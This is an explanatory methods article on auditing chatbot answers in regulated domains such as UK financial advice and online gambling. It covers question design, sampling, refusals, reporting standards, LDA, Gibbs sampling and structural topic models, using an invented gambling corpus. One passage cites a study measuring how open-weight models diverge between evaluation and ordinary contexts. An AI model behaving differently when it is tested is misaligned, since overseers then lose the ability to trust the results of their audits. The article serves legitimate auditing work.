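# Topic modelling as an audit method for what language models say about a regulated domain

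## What a topic-model audit of a chatbot is

A topic-model audit maps what chatbots say about a subject. Researchers put a set of questions to one or more chatbots, usually many times, collect thousands of answers, and run a program that looks for topics recurring across them. The results show roughly which topics come up, what share of the answers each one takes, and where one chatbot differs from another. Researchers developed topic models for collections of human writing too large to read, such as newspaper archives and scientific abstracts. Chatbot answers are a newer material, and an unusual one because they exist only at the researcher's request.

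Most interest in these audits concerns regulated domains, where law or a regulator limits what people may sell, claim or advise. A financial adviser in Britain needs authorisation to recommend a pension, a pharmacist needs a prescription to supply some medicines, and an online casino needs a licence to take bets. Chatbots answer questions in all of these fields, and users may not realise that the answers came without the checks that apply to professionals.

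### The British debate over chatbots and financial advice

People in Britain debated this publicly through much of 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets there, uses the term "perimeter" for the remit that Government and Parliament set for it. Its March 2026 perimeter report was the first to include an entry on general-purpose chatbots. The FCA wrote that people who ask ChatGPT or Claude for help with a financial decision are not receiving regulated advice, and cannot currently turn to the Financial Ombudsman, which settles complaints, or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. It also wrote that a model a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA listed the entry among issues outside its remit, separately from the changes it wants lawmakers to make, and said its focus was on helping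 consumers understand the boundary.

On this view, the product's purpose matters a great deal. Two chatbots built for different purposes could give a saver the same sentence about the same pension, and probably only one would be within the rules.

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, while only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. The first of its seven recommendations was that the FCA consider reviewing these tools within three to six months. The review would look at how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and would bring in lawyers to examine when information becomes advice during a conversation. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance,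 ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave both as they are. Mills did not call for the rules to be extended immediately.

Others doubted that the existing rules exclude chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) wrote that the FCA's conclusion about regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny", but acknowledged real legal complications. At the start of September, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* that members of the House of Lords had challenged the regulator over its remit. About a week later, Hughes reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (2026) that the FCA was considering reviewing whether the perimeter needed to expand.

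In October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that it would not advocate legislative change around AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Lawmakers set the perimeter, so the FCA is left mostly with guidance and persuasion for now. That month Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) notes that she set no deadline. It also reports that the FCA was including six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work, but does not name the seventh. In late November the FCA published guidance on AI agents, which can act for customers as well as inform them. According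 to Albu's summary in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may move into regulated activities later.

Much of the published evidence in this debate comes from surveys. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. It found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation or help from the Ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. EconoTimes also describes a separate April survey of 5,026 consumers, in which only 40% recognised that people who take investment advice from a general-purpose tool have no formal route to recourse.

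Surveys of this kind measure what people believe and do, but someone has to collect and examine the chatbots' answers to learn whether the disclaimers appear, whether the chatbots name particular products, and which risks they mention or omit.

### Terms and a running example

An audit here means a systematic outside test of a deployed system, in which the auditor gives the system inputs and examines its outputs. The method appeals to regulators, academics and journalists largely because the auditor needs no access to the system's inner workings and no help from the company that runs it. The test is systematic if the auditor follows a stated procedure that someone else could repeat. A few alarming screenshots do not meet that standard, though they may prompt an audit.

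A response is a chatbot's answer to one prompt, the text that a user types in. The responses together form the corpus, and each one usually counts as a document. A topic model is a method that finds recurring subjects in a corpus without starting from a list of them. For each subject it returns a topic, which may be a distribution over words, a cluster of documents, or a written description, depending on the method. A topic's prevalence is its share of the corpus or of one chatbot's responses.

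Coverage means which subjects on a stated list appear in the responses, and how often. The list has to come from somewhere other than the model, such as Mills's five areas of personal finance or the risk warnings that a regulator requires of licensed firms. An auditor might find a large topic about investments in a chatbot's responses and no topic about debt. Before treating this as a finding about coverage, the auditor has to compare the topics with the list, check that the questions gave the chatbot a reason to mention debt, and confirm that debt does not appear in small amounts inside other topics.

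An invented example will make the later steps easier to follow. An auditor writes 40 questions about online gambling and puts each of them 25 times to each of three chatbots. This gives

40 × 25 × 3 = 3,000 responses,

or 1,000 from each chatbot and 75 to each question. Of the 3,000, 2,700 (90%) end with the same advice to call a gambling helpline, and 60 (2%) recommend a site that has no licence. Researchers have tested real chatbots on gambling too, but in a real corpus nobody knows the true numbers beforehand. Here they are fixed, so it is possible to ask of any method whether it would bring them to light.

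The two totals don't show how the 60 recommendations were distributed across chatbots or questions. All 60 could have come from one chatbot, making up 6% of its responses, or each of the three could have produced 20. A single badly handled question could also account for all 60, since each question yields 75 responses. The totals also don't show how many of the 60 responses end with the helpline advice. All of them might, or none might, because 300 responses lack it. A regulator would probably regard these as quite different situations.

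### The steps of an audit

The auditor first writes the questions, deciding what sort of person is asking each one and what that person wants to know. In the gambling example, one question might come from a beginner choosing a site and another from somebody who has lost more than they can afford. If the questions give the chatbots no occasion to raise a subject, no later step in the audit can recover it.

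Next the auditor collects the answers. The auditor normally asks each question in a fresh conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Each question is repeated because a chatbot can give different answers to identical wording. With each response the auditor stores the question, the name and version of the chatbot, the date and the number of the repeat. Without these records, nobody can later trace a topic back to the chatbot or the question that produced it.

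To clean the text, the auditor removes formatting marks, web links and failed or empty responses. A harder decision is what to do with boilerplate, the wording that recurs whatever the question, such as the helpline advice in the example. If the advice stays in, nine responses in ten share a passage largely unrelated to the user's question, and the model may turn that passage into a topic or mix its words into many other topics. If the auditor deletes it, the topics describe the remaining text better, but the results omit the most common feature of the corpus. A sensible course is to count how often the passage appears, then remove it, and report both the count and the removal.

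The auditor then fits the model by running the program on the cleaned corpus. Many methods require the auditor to choose the number of topics, K, in advance. The output may be a ranked list of words for each topic, such as "deposit, limit, budget, week, spend", or groups of similar responses.

A researcher then reads each topic's top words, and preferably a sample of the responses, and gives the topic a short name such as "setting spending limits". The name is an interpretation, because the word list above would fit equally well with responses that urge users to set limits or explain how to raise them.

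Finally, the auditor compares the chatbots by calculating the prevalence of each topic in each chatbot's 1,000 responses. If the topic on spending limits is several times as common in one chatbot's responses as in another's, the auditor has to read the responses to find out why. One chatbot may be more cautious, or it may just write longer answers that cover more subjects.

Auditors rarely finish in a single pass. While labelling topics, they often find that a meaningless one comes from leftover formatting, and they go back to clean the text again. This is normal and useful, but it also lets them keep adjusting until the topics look right, so a credible audit includes a record of their choices.

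### Grading answers and counting words

Two older and simpler methods also turn a pile of responses into numbers, and for some purposes they do it better.

One method is to grade each response against a key. The auditor decides beforehand what a correct or lawful answer contains, and human graders or a second language model mark every response. For the gambling corpus, a grader could check each site that a response recommends against the public register of licensed operators. If done carefully, this finds the 60 bad recommendations and shows which chatbot made them. Mills's question about where information turns into advice also requires grading, because somebody with legal training has to define advice before anyone can mark responses for it. However, a key covers only what its writer thought of.

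The other is to count words on a fixed list. A search for the helpline's name or number would find the 2,700 responses in seconds, and anyone could repeat it and get the same total. A count like this would be a reasonable way for the FCA to start checking how consistently chatbots attach the disclaimers Rusu asked for, at least where the wording is standard. Word lists do badly when meaning depends on context. A search for "unlicensed" picks up every response that warns users away from unlicensed sites, but it will probably miss the 60 that recommend one, because those responses are likely to give the brand name without mentioning licences.

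Topic modelling is exploratory, so it can reveal a subject that nobody had put on a key or a list. If one of the chatbots often explained how to fund a betting account with cryptocurrency, an auditor could find a topic full of words about wallets and transfers without having thought to look for it. The other two methods would show this only if somebody had guessed it in advance.

A drawback of topic models is that a topic shows what responses are about but not whether they are correct. Responses that recommend a licensed site and responses that recommend an unlicensed one use much the same vocabulary about bonuses, odds and withdrawals, so they can easily end up in the same topic. The 60 responses are also few beside the 2,700 that share a closing passage, and an auditor who read only the topic labels could miss them altogether. It therefore makes sense to run the topic model first, to learn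 what the responses cover, and then apply a key to the topics where a wrong answer could do harm. In the gambling corpus, that would mean pulling out every response in the topic about choosing a site and checking the sites by name.

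## How the questions and the sampling decide what an audit can find

In a corpus that an auditor creates, a subject's share depends first on how many questions the auditor wrote about it. In the gambling example, each of the 40 questions yields 75 of the 3,000 responses, or 2.5%. If ten of the questions are about bonuses, roughly a quarter of the corpus will be about bonuses, whichever chatbots the auditor tests. In a newspaper's archive, by contrast, the share of articles about elections reflects what the newspaper published.

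### How questions turn into topics

Seventy-five answers to a question about deposit limits share a lot of vocabulary, and little of it appears in 75 answers about betting odds. Topic models group words that occur together, so with K (the number of topics) near 40, the model may roughly reproduce the question list as 40 topics, each covering about 2.5% of the corpus. The auditor would then learn little that wasn't already in that list. A smaller K tends to merge related questions, while a larger K can separate different kinds of answer to the same question.

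An auditor can easily check how many responses in each topic come from each question. If 70 of a topic's 75 responses answer the same question, the topic mostly reflects that question. A topic about gambling harm that appears in answers to 20 questions on odds, bonuses and payment methods is more informative, because the auditor didn't ask about it. Comparisons between chatbots are also fairly reliable, because all three received the same questions. If a topic accounts for 6% of one chatbot's responses and 1% of another's, the question list alone can't explain the difference.

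How much a response depends on the prompt varies with what the auditor measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 repeats of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of the ideas, the choice of model for 41%, and chance differences between repeats for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4%, the model for 51% and repeats for 34%. All 10 prompts set the same task, so forty questions on different gambling subjects would presumably explain far more of the variation in vocabulary.

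### Where the questions come from

Many auditors write their own questions or have a language model write them, which lets them choose the subjects and easily build matched sets. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 100 questions in 10 categories on subjects sensitive in China, and put them to eight models and chatbots. The answers from DeepSeek-R1 on its developer's own service differed significantly from the others, but those from the same model on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on a matched set of 100 questions about American politics, which helped to rule out a general difference in how DeepSeek-R1 handles politics.

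Such an audit tests for behaviour that somebody already suspects. Arbabi and Kerschbaum describe their method as a way to confirm those suspicions in a chosen domain, and do not offer it as a way to list everything a model might do. When a language model writes the questions, the audit is also limited to what that model generates as likely user questions. GPT-4o might never generate one from a gambler who wants to get round a self-exclusion scheme.

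Questions from real users reduce this problem. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) drew on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two public collections of conversations between people and language models. A small model flagged 3,432 queries that seemed to ask for commercial advice. The researchers used 593 of them to refine their definition, then read the other 2,839 and confirmed 2,528. From these they selected 117 questions about physical products, with a median length of eight words, and submitted them with the original spelling.

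Real questions still come from particular people, and users in those two collections tend to be interested in technology. The set also can't show how common such requests are, because nobody checked the queries that the small model did not select. For its health audit, *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 questions from an online medical consultation service. The patients had written to physicians, so the study left out questions that addressed the reader as a doctor. Auditors can also ask survey respondents to write prompts, which gives the auditors some control over who asks.

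A third approach gives the model almost nothing to respond to. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 seed prompts in six styles, including "Actually," and prompts made only of punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Sixteen models from four families each produced 16,000 texts, or 256,000 in all. They cut passages where a model had started repeating itself and used another language model to label each text by subject.

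The model families clearly differed in the subjects they wrote about. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) together made up more than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, compared with 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. Religion accounted for 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen also produced a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions.

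These patterns held up under several checks. When two other language models relabelled a sample of 32,768 texts, each agreed with the original labeller on 72% to 75% of them, and the differences between families remained. Splitting the prompts at random within each style changed little. The style did matter. Openings such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, so even a prompt with no subject seems to push the topics in some direction.

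Nearly empty prompts reveal a model's defaults, but they are a poor way to audit a regulated domain. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, or about six in a corpus of 3,000. Kwon and Zou also point out that a subject's rarity in this test doesn't mean the model handles it badly when asked about it. Consumer chatbots always use a chat template, and when Kwon and Zou added one to their seed prompts, the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

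### Why 25 answers are not 25 independent documents

Repeating a question shows how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance, but not how it would answer a different question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's responses to one prompt, but that treating them like answers from different people exaggerates the sample size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about tests of language models and recommends calculating uncertainty from the average for each question.

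Suppose a topic appears in 200 of one chatbot's 1,000 gambling responses. If all 1,000 were independent, the standard error of that 20% would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points,

and a 95% interval would run from about 17.5% to 22.5%. But suppose the 200 responses are all the answers to eight questions, and the topic never appears under the other 32. The auditor then has 40 observations, eight of them 100% and the rest 0%. The standard error rises to 6.4 points and the interval runs from about 7% to 33%.

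Most corpora fall somewhere between these two cases. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to this problem, measures how far:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of responses to each question. ρ is 0 when responses to the same question are no more alike than responses to different questions, and 1 when they are all the same on the feature being measured. With 25 responses per question and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 13, so 1,000 responses give about as much information as 77 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they give as much as 40 independent ones.

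An auditor can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling questions, which is called a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 40 questions at random with replacement from the list of 40, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 25 responses to each drawn question and calculates the topic's prevalence in the resulting set. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two chatbots, the program uses the same draw of questions for both and records the difference in each round. This usually gives a narrower interval than separate draws would, because questions that bring up a topic in one chatbot tend to do so in the other. The procedure treats the topics as fixed, so it leaves out any uncertainty about the topic model.

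Rare events can make bootstrap estimates unreliable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a bootstrap that resampled 20 test items, each with 84 responses. For refusals, the bootstrap broadly agreed with a standard test (p-values of 0.062 and 0.050). For harmful answers, the p-values were 0.18 and 0.025, because a few resamples contained hardly any clear contrast to estimate from. In the gambling corpus, if all 60 recommendations of an unlicensed site came from one question, more than a third of the resamples would leave that question out and contain no bad recommendations. The 60 recommendations would still be a finding about that question, but the auditor could say little about how often the problem arises across gambling questions in general.

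Resampling questions makes sense only if the 40 questions stand in for a larger set that people might ask. Auditors rarely draw their questions at random from such a set, so the interval is at best a rough guide to results from similar questions. An auditor who cares only about these 40, perhaps because a regulator specified them, can resample the responses within each question instead. Haase and colleagues did this with their ten prompts and got narrow intervals, such as 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of originality. These intervals describe those ten prompts well, but a different ten could give a quite different share.

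Opinions differ on how many questions are enough. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters, and the gambling audit falls short of it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that no single cutoff works in every case. It also recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. An audit of three chatbots can therefore compare them but can't support claims about chatbots in general.

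Repeating each question soon stops improving estimates of prevalence. Miller gives an example where each answer scores 0 or 1 and questions range evenly from never to always scoring 1. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, if an auditor collects 1,000 responses, 200 questions with five answers each would give a standard error about half that of 40 questions with 25 answers each. Repeats matter more for finding rare answers. If a chatbot recommends an unlicensed site in 2% of its answers to a particular question, an auditor who collects three answers will miss it 94% of the time, and one who collects 25 will miss it about 60% of the time.

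### How much real answers vary

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating prompts alone gave a misleading picture of how stable models' financial advice was. The researchers asked seven models what share of a household's financial assets should be in stocks, using profiles of 800 real American households. A national survey had asked each household about its willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009, and the researchers wrote one prompt with each answer, keeping everything else the same. Sending an identical prompt twice changed the recommended share by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Switching from the household's first answer to its second changed it by 10.5 to 16.3 points, even though many households had given the same answer both times. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share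 moved by 24 to 35 points.

An auditor who gave these models one client's profile 25 times would have seen very consistent advice, and might not have noticed how much it depended on a single answer in the prompt. Rewording the rest of the prompt made little difference to how much the advice changed with that answer. Bakshi and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling households, and the gambling auditor should resample questions for much the same reason.

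Product recommendations were much less steady. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of their 117 questions three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, developer versions of both, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview above its results. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of items two responses share divided by the number of different items across both. The products named in two runs of the same question had an average overlap of 18% on the ChatGPT website, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are probably somewhat higher, because the count treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

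### Consumer chatbots and developer access

Audits often collect responses through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions and fix the settings. Most people use a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions, search tools and safeguards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing the website's answer. The sources ChatGPT cited through the API and on the website overlapped by 12.0% on average, compared with 26.0% between repeated runs on the website. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8% and 29.8%. The API and website therefore differed by more than the chance variation between runs. The study can't show why, partly because the logged-out ChatGPT site didn't disclose which model it was running.

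That comparison covered sources but not the products recommended. Pu and colleagues compared the text of health answers. They asked each of 50 questions three times on the ChatGPT website and three times through the API, for two model versions. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words on the website and 268 through the API. The medical content differed much less. The conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that an answer mentioned but the question did not overlapped by 0.65 between repeats by the same route and by 0.62 between routes.

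A topic model of health subjects might therefore give roughly similar results from the API or the website, but topics made up of disclaimers, offers and follow-up questions would probably differ. GPT-5.4 used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role in 42% of API responses and 25% of website responses. Nearly all of GPT-5.3's website responses invited the user to continue, compared with 71% of its API responses, but GPT-5.4 did this more often through the API. An auditor therefore can't work out a correction for one version and apply it to the next. Anyone checking the disclaimers that the FCA has asked AI providers for would need to collect answers from the products consumers use.

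### Refusals

Some prompts get no answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied this in chatbots from 2024, when companies were limiting what their products would say about elections. They looked for cases in which a separate safeguard replaced the answer with a standard message. For the largest test, they wrote 100 questions about the European Parliament and US presidential elections, translated them into nine other languages, and put every version to Microsoft's Copilot twice, for a total of 2,000 queries.

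Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. In a smaller manual test, Google's Gemini blocked 98% of election prompts and ChatGPT blocked very few. The researchers retested Copilot three months later with 50 of the European questions in four languages. The rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. An audit in English alone would have missed the gap between languages, and its main result would have been out of date within three months.

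In a topic-model audit, the auditor needs to count refusals as a separate class before fitting the model. Otherwise, identical refusal messages would form a topic unrelated to gambling, or disappear if the cleaning step removes very short texts. A topic's prevalence also depends on whether refusals are included in the total. Suppose two chatbots each discuss choosing a betting site in 140 of 1,000 responses, but one of them refuses 300 prompts. The topic appears in 14% of each chatbot's responses, but in 20% of the answers from the chatbot that refuses. Both percentages are correct, but a report that gives only one could mislead.

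The auditor needs a rule for borderline cases too. ChatGPT sometimes replied that it had no information about an election result, which Stanusch and colleagues distinguished from a block. A response that declines to name a betting site but explains how to check a licence counts as an answer. Technical failures and searches that produced no AI Overview are also distinct from refusals. A count of zero refusals is still worth reporting. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* records none in 100 responses. Whether a refusal is good depends on the question. Refusing to recommend an unlicensed casino protects the user, but refusing to explain where to get help with a gambling problem does not.

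### What a methods section must state

Health researchers have a reporting standard for studies of this kind, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). Practice has been uneven, and *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* cites a review that found large differences in how studies reported model versions, dates, settings and prompts. The name of a chatbot is not enough, because, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* notes, the same name can refer to different underlying models over time. For a topic-model audit, the minimum is roughly this:

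| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier for an API; for a consumer chatbot, the name on the screen and a note that the underlying version may be unknown |
| Date | The first and last day of collection, and any known update in between |
| Interface | Website, app or API; whether the user was logged in; country and language |
| Settings | System instructions, temperature (which controls how much chance enters the wording), web search, memory and reasoning level, including any left at the default |
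| Prompts | The full text as sent, where the questions came from, and the rules for leaving any out |
| Repetitions | The number per question, whether each began a new conversation, and the counts of refusals and failures |

Some auditors lower the temperature to make repeated answers more alike. Miller advises against this unless the lower setting is what the auditor wants to study, because lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions. The *validity-guided workflow* recommends keeping the complete raw responses so that others can redo the cleaning and analysis after a company withdraws the model.

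Pu and colleagues collected their main set of responses between 1 and 22 April 2026, after the latest update to GPT-5.3 on 16 March and before its successor came out on 23 April. Because they report these dates, a reader can tell which version of the product gave the answers, and that users may have met a different one the day after collection ended.

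## Topics as word distributions

Once each response is stored with its question, chatbot and date, an auditor can look for topics. The oldest methods still in wide use rely only on word counts. They define a topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Every word in the corpus has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. A topic that an auditor might label "licensing" would give fairly high probabilities to "licence", "regulator" and "register", and a very low one to "jackpot". Published tables usually show only the five or ten most probable words.

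### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, set out the standard method, which most people call LDA. It starts from an imaginary procedure for writing a document:

1. Choose how many words the document will have.
2. Choose its mixture of topics, such as 75% bonuses and 25% licensing.
3. For each word, pick a topic at random according to that mixture, then pick a word at random from that topic's distribution.

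This procedure is useful because a program can run it in reverse, starting from the real documents and working out which topics and mixtures would have been likely to produce them. It is not a realistic account of how people or chatbots write.

Suppose "licence" has a probability of 1% in the licensing topic and 0.025% in the bonus topic. In a response with the mixture above, the chance that any given word is "licence" is

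0.75 × 0.00025 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0027,

or about one word in 370. Nearly all of that comes from the licensing topic, although the topic makes up only a quarter of the response.

An older model that Blei and colleagues compare with LDA gives each document a single topic. That is a poor fit for chatbot answers, since one response about choosing a betting site may cover licences, bonuses and payment methods and end with a helpline number. LDA allows several topics in one response. It also lets a word belong to several topics, so "limit" can have a high probability both in a topic about deposit limits and in one about maximum payouts.

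The procedure also needs two priors, α and β, which are numbers that describe the mixtures and the topics before the program processes any text. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, explain them as imaginary counts. α is the number of words that each topic starts with in every document, and β is the number of times that each word in the vocabulary starts out in every topic. Both can be fractions. They prevent the program from assigning zero probability to a topic in a response, or to a word in a topic, just because the combination hasn't turned up yet. (Blei and colleagues use β for the word probabilities themselves and η for the prior called β here.) The auditor also has to choose K, the number of topics.

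Blei and colleagues call LDA's latent variables "topics", but in a footnote they "make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness in describing sets of words. An auditor who uses LDA and reports that a chatbot "discusses responsible gambling" is therefore adding an interpretation that LDA doesn't provide.

### Gibbs sampling

Running the procedure in reverse is hard because there are so many possibilities. If the 3,000 gambling responses average 150 words after cleaning, the corpus has 450,000 words, and with 40 topics there are 40 to the power of 450,000 ways to assign topics to the words. Blei and colleagues used an approximation that turns this into an optimisation problem. Griffiths and Steyvers, in *Finding scientific topics*, used Gibbs sampling instead, which is easier to follow because it deals with one word at a time.

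The program begins by assigning every word in the corpus to a topic at random. It then goes through the corpus repeatedly. At each word it takes that word out of the counts, calculates the chance of each topic given where all the other words currently sit, draws a new topic according to those chances, and puts the word back. The chance of topic k is proportional to

(n_dk + α) × (n_kw + β) / (n_k + Vβ).

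Here n_dk is the number of other words in the same document currently assigned to topic k, n_kw is the number of times this word is assigned to topic k across the corpus, n_k is the total number of words assigned to topic k, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The left-hand bracket measures how common topic k already is in the document, and the rest measures how typical the word is of that topic.

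Take a short response with 41 words left after cleaning. Thirty are in the bonus topic, ten are in the licensing topic, and the program has reached the last one, "licence". Each topic holds 20,000 words from the whole corpus. Elsewhere, "licence" is in the bonus topic 5 times, in the licensing topic 200 times, and in no other topic. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and V = 2,000, the two values are

bonuses: 30.1 × 5.01 / 20,020 ≈ 0.0075

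licensing: 10.1 × 200.01 / 20,020 ≈ 0.1009.

Dividing each by their sum gives 7% for bonuses and 93% for licensing. Licensing comes out ahead because the word favours it by about forty to one, while the response favours bonuses by only about three to one. The program draws a topic at random with these probabilities rather than always choosing the likelier one, so it would assign "licence" to bonuses on about one pass in fourteen.

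The 93% is the chance that one word is assigned to the licensing topic. If it is, 11 of the response's 41 words (27%) are in that topic, and the response is still mostly about bonuses. The 93% also doesn't measure whether the response gives sound advice about licences. "This site holds a licence" and "you won't need a site with a licence" each contribute one occurrence of "licence", and the rule gives the same result for both if the other counts are the same.

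As the passes go on, words that often appear together tend to settle in the same topics. The program discards the early passes, when the assignments are still close to random, and then saves one or more later ones. From a saved pass it estimates the share of topic k in a document as

(n_dk + α) / (n_d + Kα),

where n_d is the number of words in the document. Steyvers and Griffiths show that the method can recover topics when the answer is known. They made 16 tiny documents from two topics, one giving equal probability to "money", "loan" and "bank" and the other to "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes the estimates for the money topic were 32%, 29% and 39%, and for the river topic 25%, 40% and 35%, against a true value of a third for each. "Bank" had ended up in both, as it should. Real responses don't come from LDA's procedure, so a test like this checks the arithmetic and not whether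 the procedure suits the material.

### What the priors change

The settings α and β, particularly α, can alter an audit's results, though papers often report them as routine. Suppose the 41-word response had no words in the licensing topic so far and 40 in the bonus topic. With α = 0.1, "licence" would have a 9% chance of being assigned to the licensing topic. With α = 1.25, the chance would be 55%. A small α makes a word less likely to be assigned to a topic that has no other words in the document, so each response ends up with a few dominant topics. According to Steyvers and Griffiths, the prior favours mixtures concentrated on a few topics when α is below 1.

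They also recommend α = 50/K and β = 0.01 as values that worked well on many collections, and the 50/K rule is still common. *Academic discourse on ChatGPT in social sciences* (Tao and Shen, 2025) uses it with β = 0.1 to model 1,227 research abstracts. The rule sets α below 1 only when K is above 50. With 40 topics α is 1.25, and with six, the number of themes Tao and Shen report, it is about 8.3. The rule adds 50 imaginary words to every document, whatever the value of K.

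That matters little in a long article but quite a lot in a chatbot's answer. If all 150 words of a response belong to one of 40 topics, the estimated share of that topic is 151.25/200, or 76%, and the formula spreads the other 24% over the remaining 39 topics. With α = 0.1 the estimate is 97%. The 50 added words also affect short answers more than long ones, so two chatbots could show different prevalence for a topic partly because their answers differ in length. An auditor can repeat the analysis with a smaller α to see whether the differences between chatbots remain.

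β affects how fine the topics are. Griffiths and Steyvers expect a large β to produce a few broad topics, at about the level of whole scientific disciplines, and a small β to produce more topics about specific areas of research. In the gambling corpus, a large β might give one topic about payments where a small one separates cryptocurrency wallets from bank cards.

Prevalence in LDA is normally the average of these shares over a set of responses, so it measures how much of the text a topic takes up, not how many responses mention it. If the helpline advice at the end of 2,700 gambling responses runs to 30 words after cleaning, it accounts for 81,000 of the corpus's 450,000 words. A topic that captured it perfectly would have a prevalence of about 18%, although the advice appears in 90% of responses. A regulator who wants to know how often users see a warning needs the 90% figure, and a reader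 who saw only the 18% could badly misjudge the chatbots.

### The structural topic model

LDA uses only the words of each response and ignores whatever else the auditor knows about it. An auditor can fit LDA and then average the topic shares for each chatbot, as many researchers do with newspapers or authors. Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi, in *A Model of Text for Experimentation in the Social Sciences*, point out a tension in this practice, because the model treats all documents as interchangeable and the researcher then reports that they differ systematically by source.

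Their alternative, the structural topic model (STM), includes known facts about each document, called covariates. In an audit, these might be the chatbot, the question, the language or the date of collection. STM can use them in two parts of the model.

A prevalence covariate affects how much of a document each topic takes up. In place of LDA's single prior for all mixtures, STM gives each response a set of scores, one per topic, whose expected values depend on its covariates through a linear formula. It then converts the scores into shares:

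share of topic k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all topics.

With two topics, scores of 1.1 and 0 give shares of about 75% and 25%. The scores can be correlated, so the model can represent that responses about bonuses tend to mention wagering requirements too.

A content covariate affects which words a topic uses. STM starts from each word's frequency in the whole corpus and adjusts it for the topic, for the document's group, and for the combination of the two. *stm*, the paper that describes the software (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2019), uses posts from six American political blogs in 2008 as its example. Liberal and conservative blogs both wrote about Guantanamo, but within that topic the liberal ones tended to use "torture" and the conservative ones words like "illegal" and "law". Two chatbots could likewise give the same share of their text to choosing a betting site,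 but one might write about licences and regulators and the other about popularity and trust. Comparing prevalence alone would not reveal this difference. The software accepts only one content covariate, which must be categorical, and computing time rises quickly with the number of categories.

After fitting the model, the auditor can run a regression with the topic's share of each response as the outcome. For three chatbots, A, B and C, the formula is

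share = b₀ + b₁ × (answer from B) + b₂ × (answer from C) + error,

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. For a topic on spending limits, the output might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (chatbot A) | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| Chatbot B | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Chatbot C | −0.005 | 0.006 |

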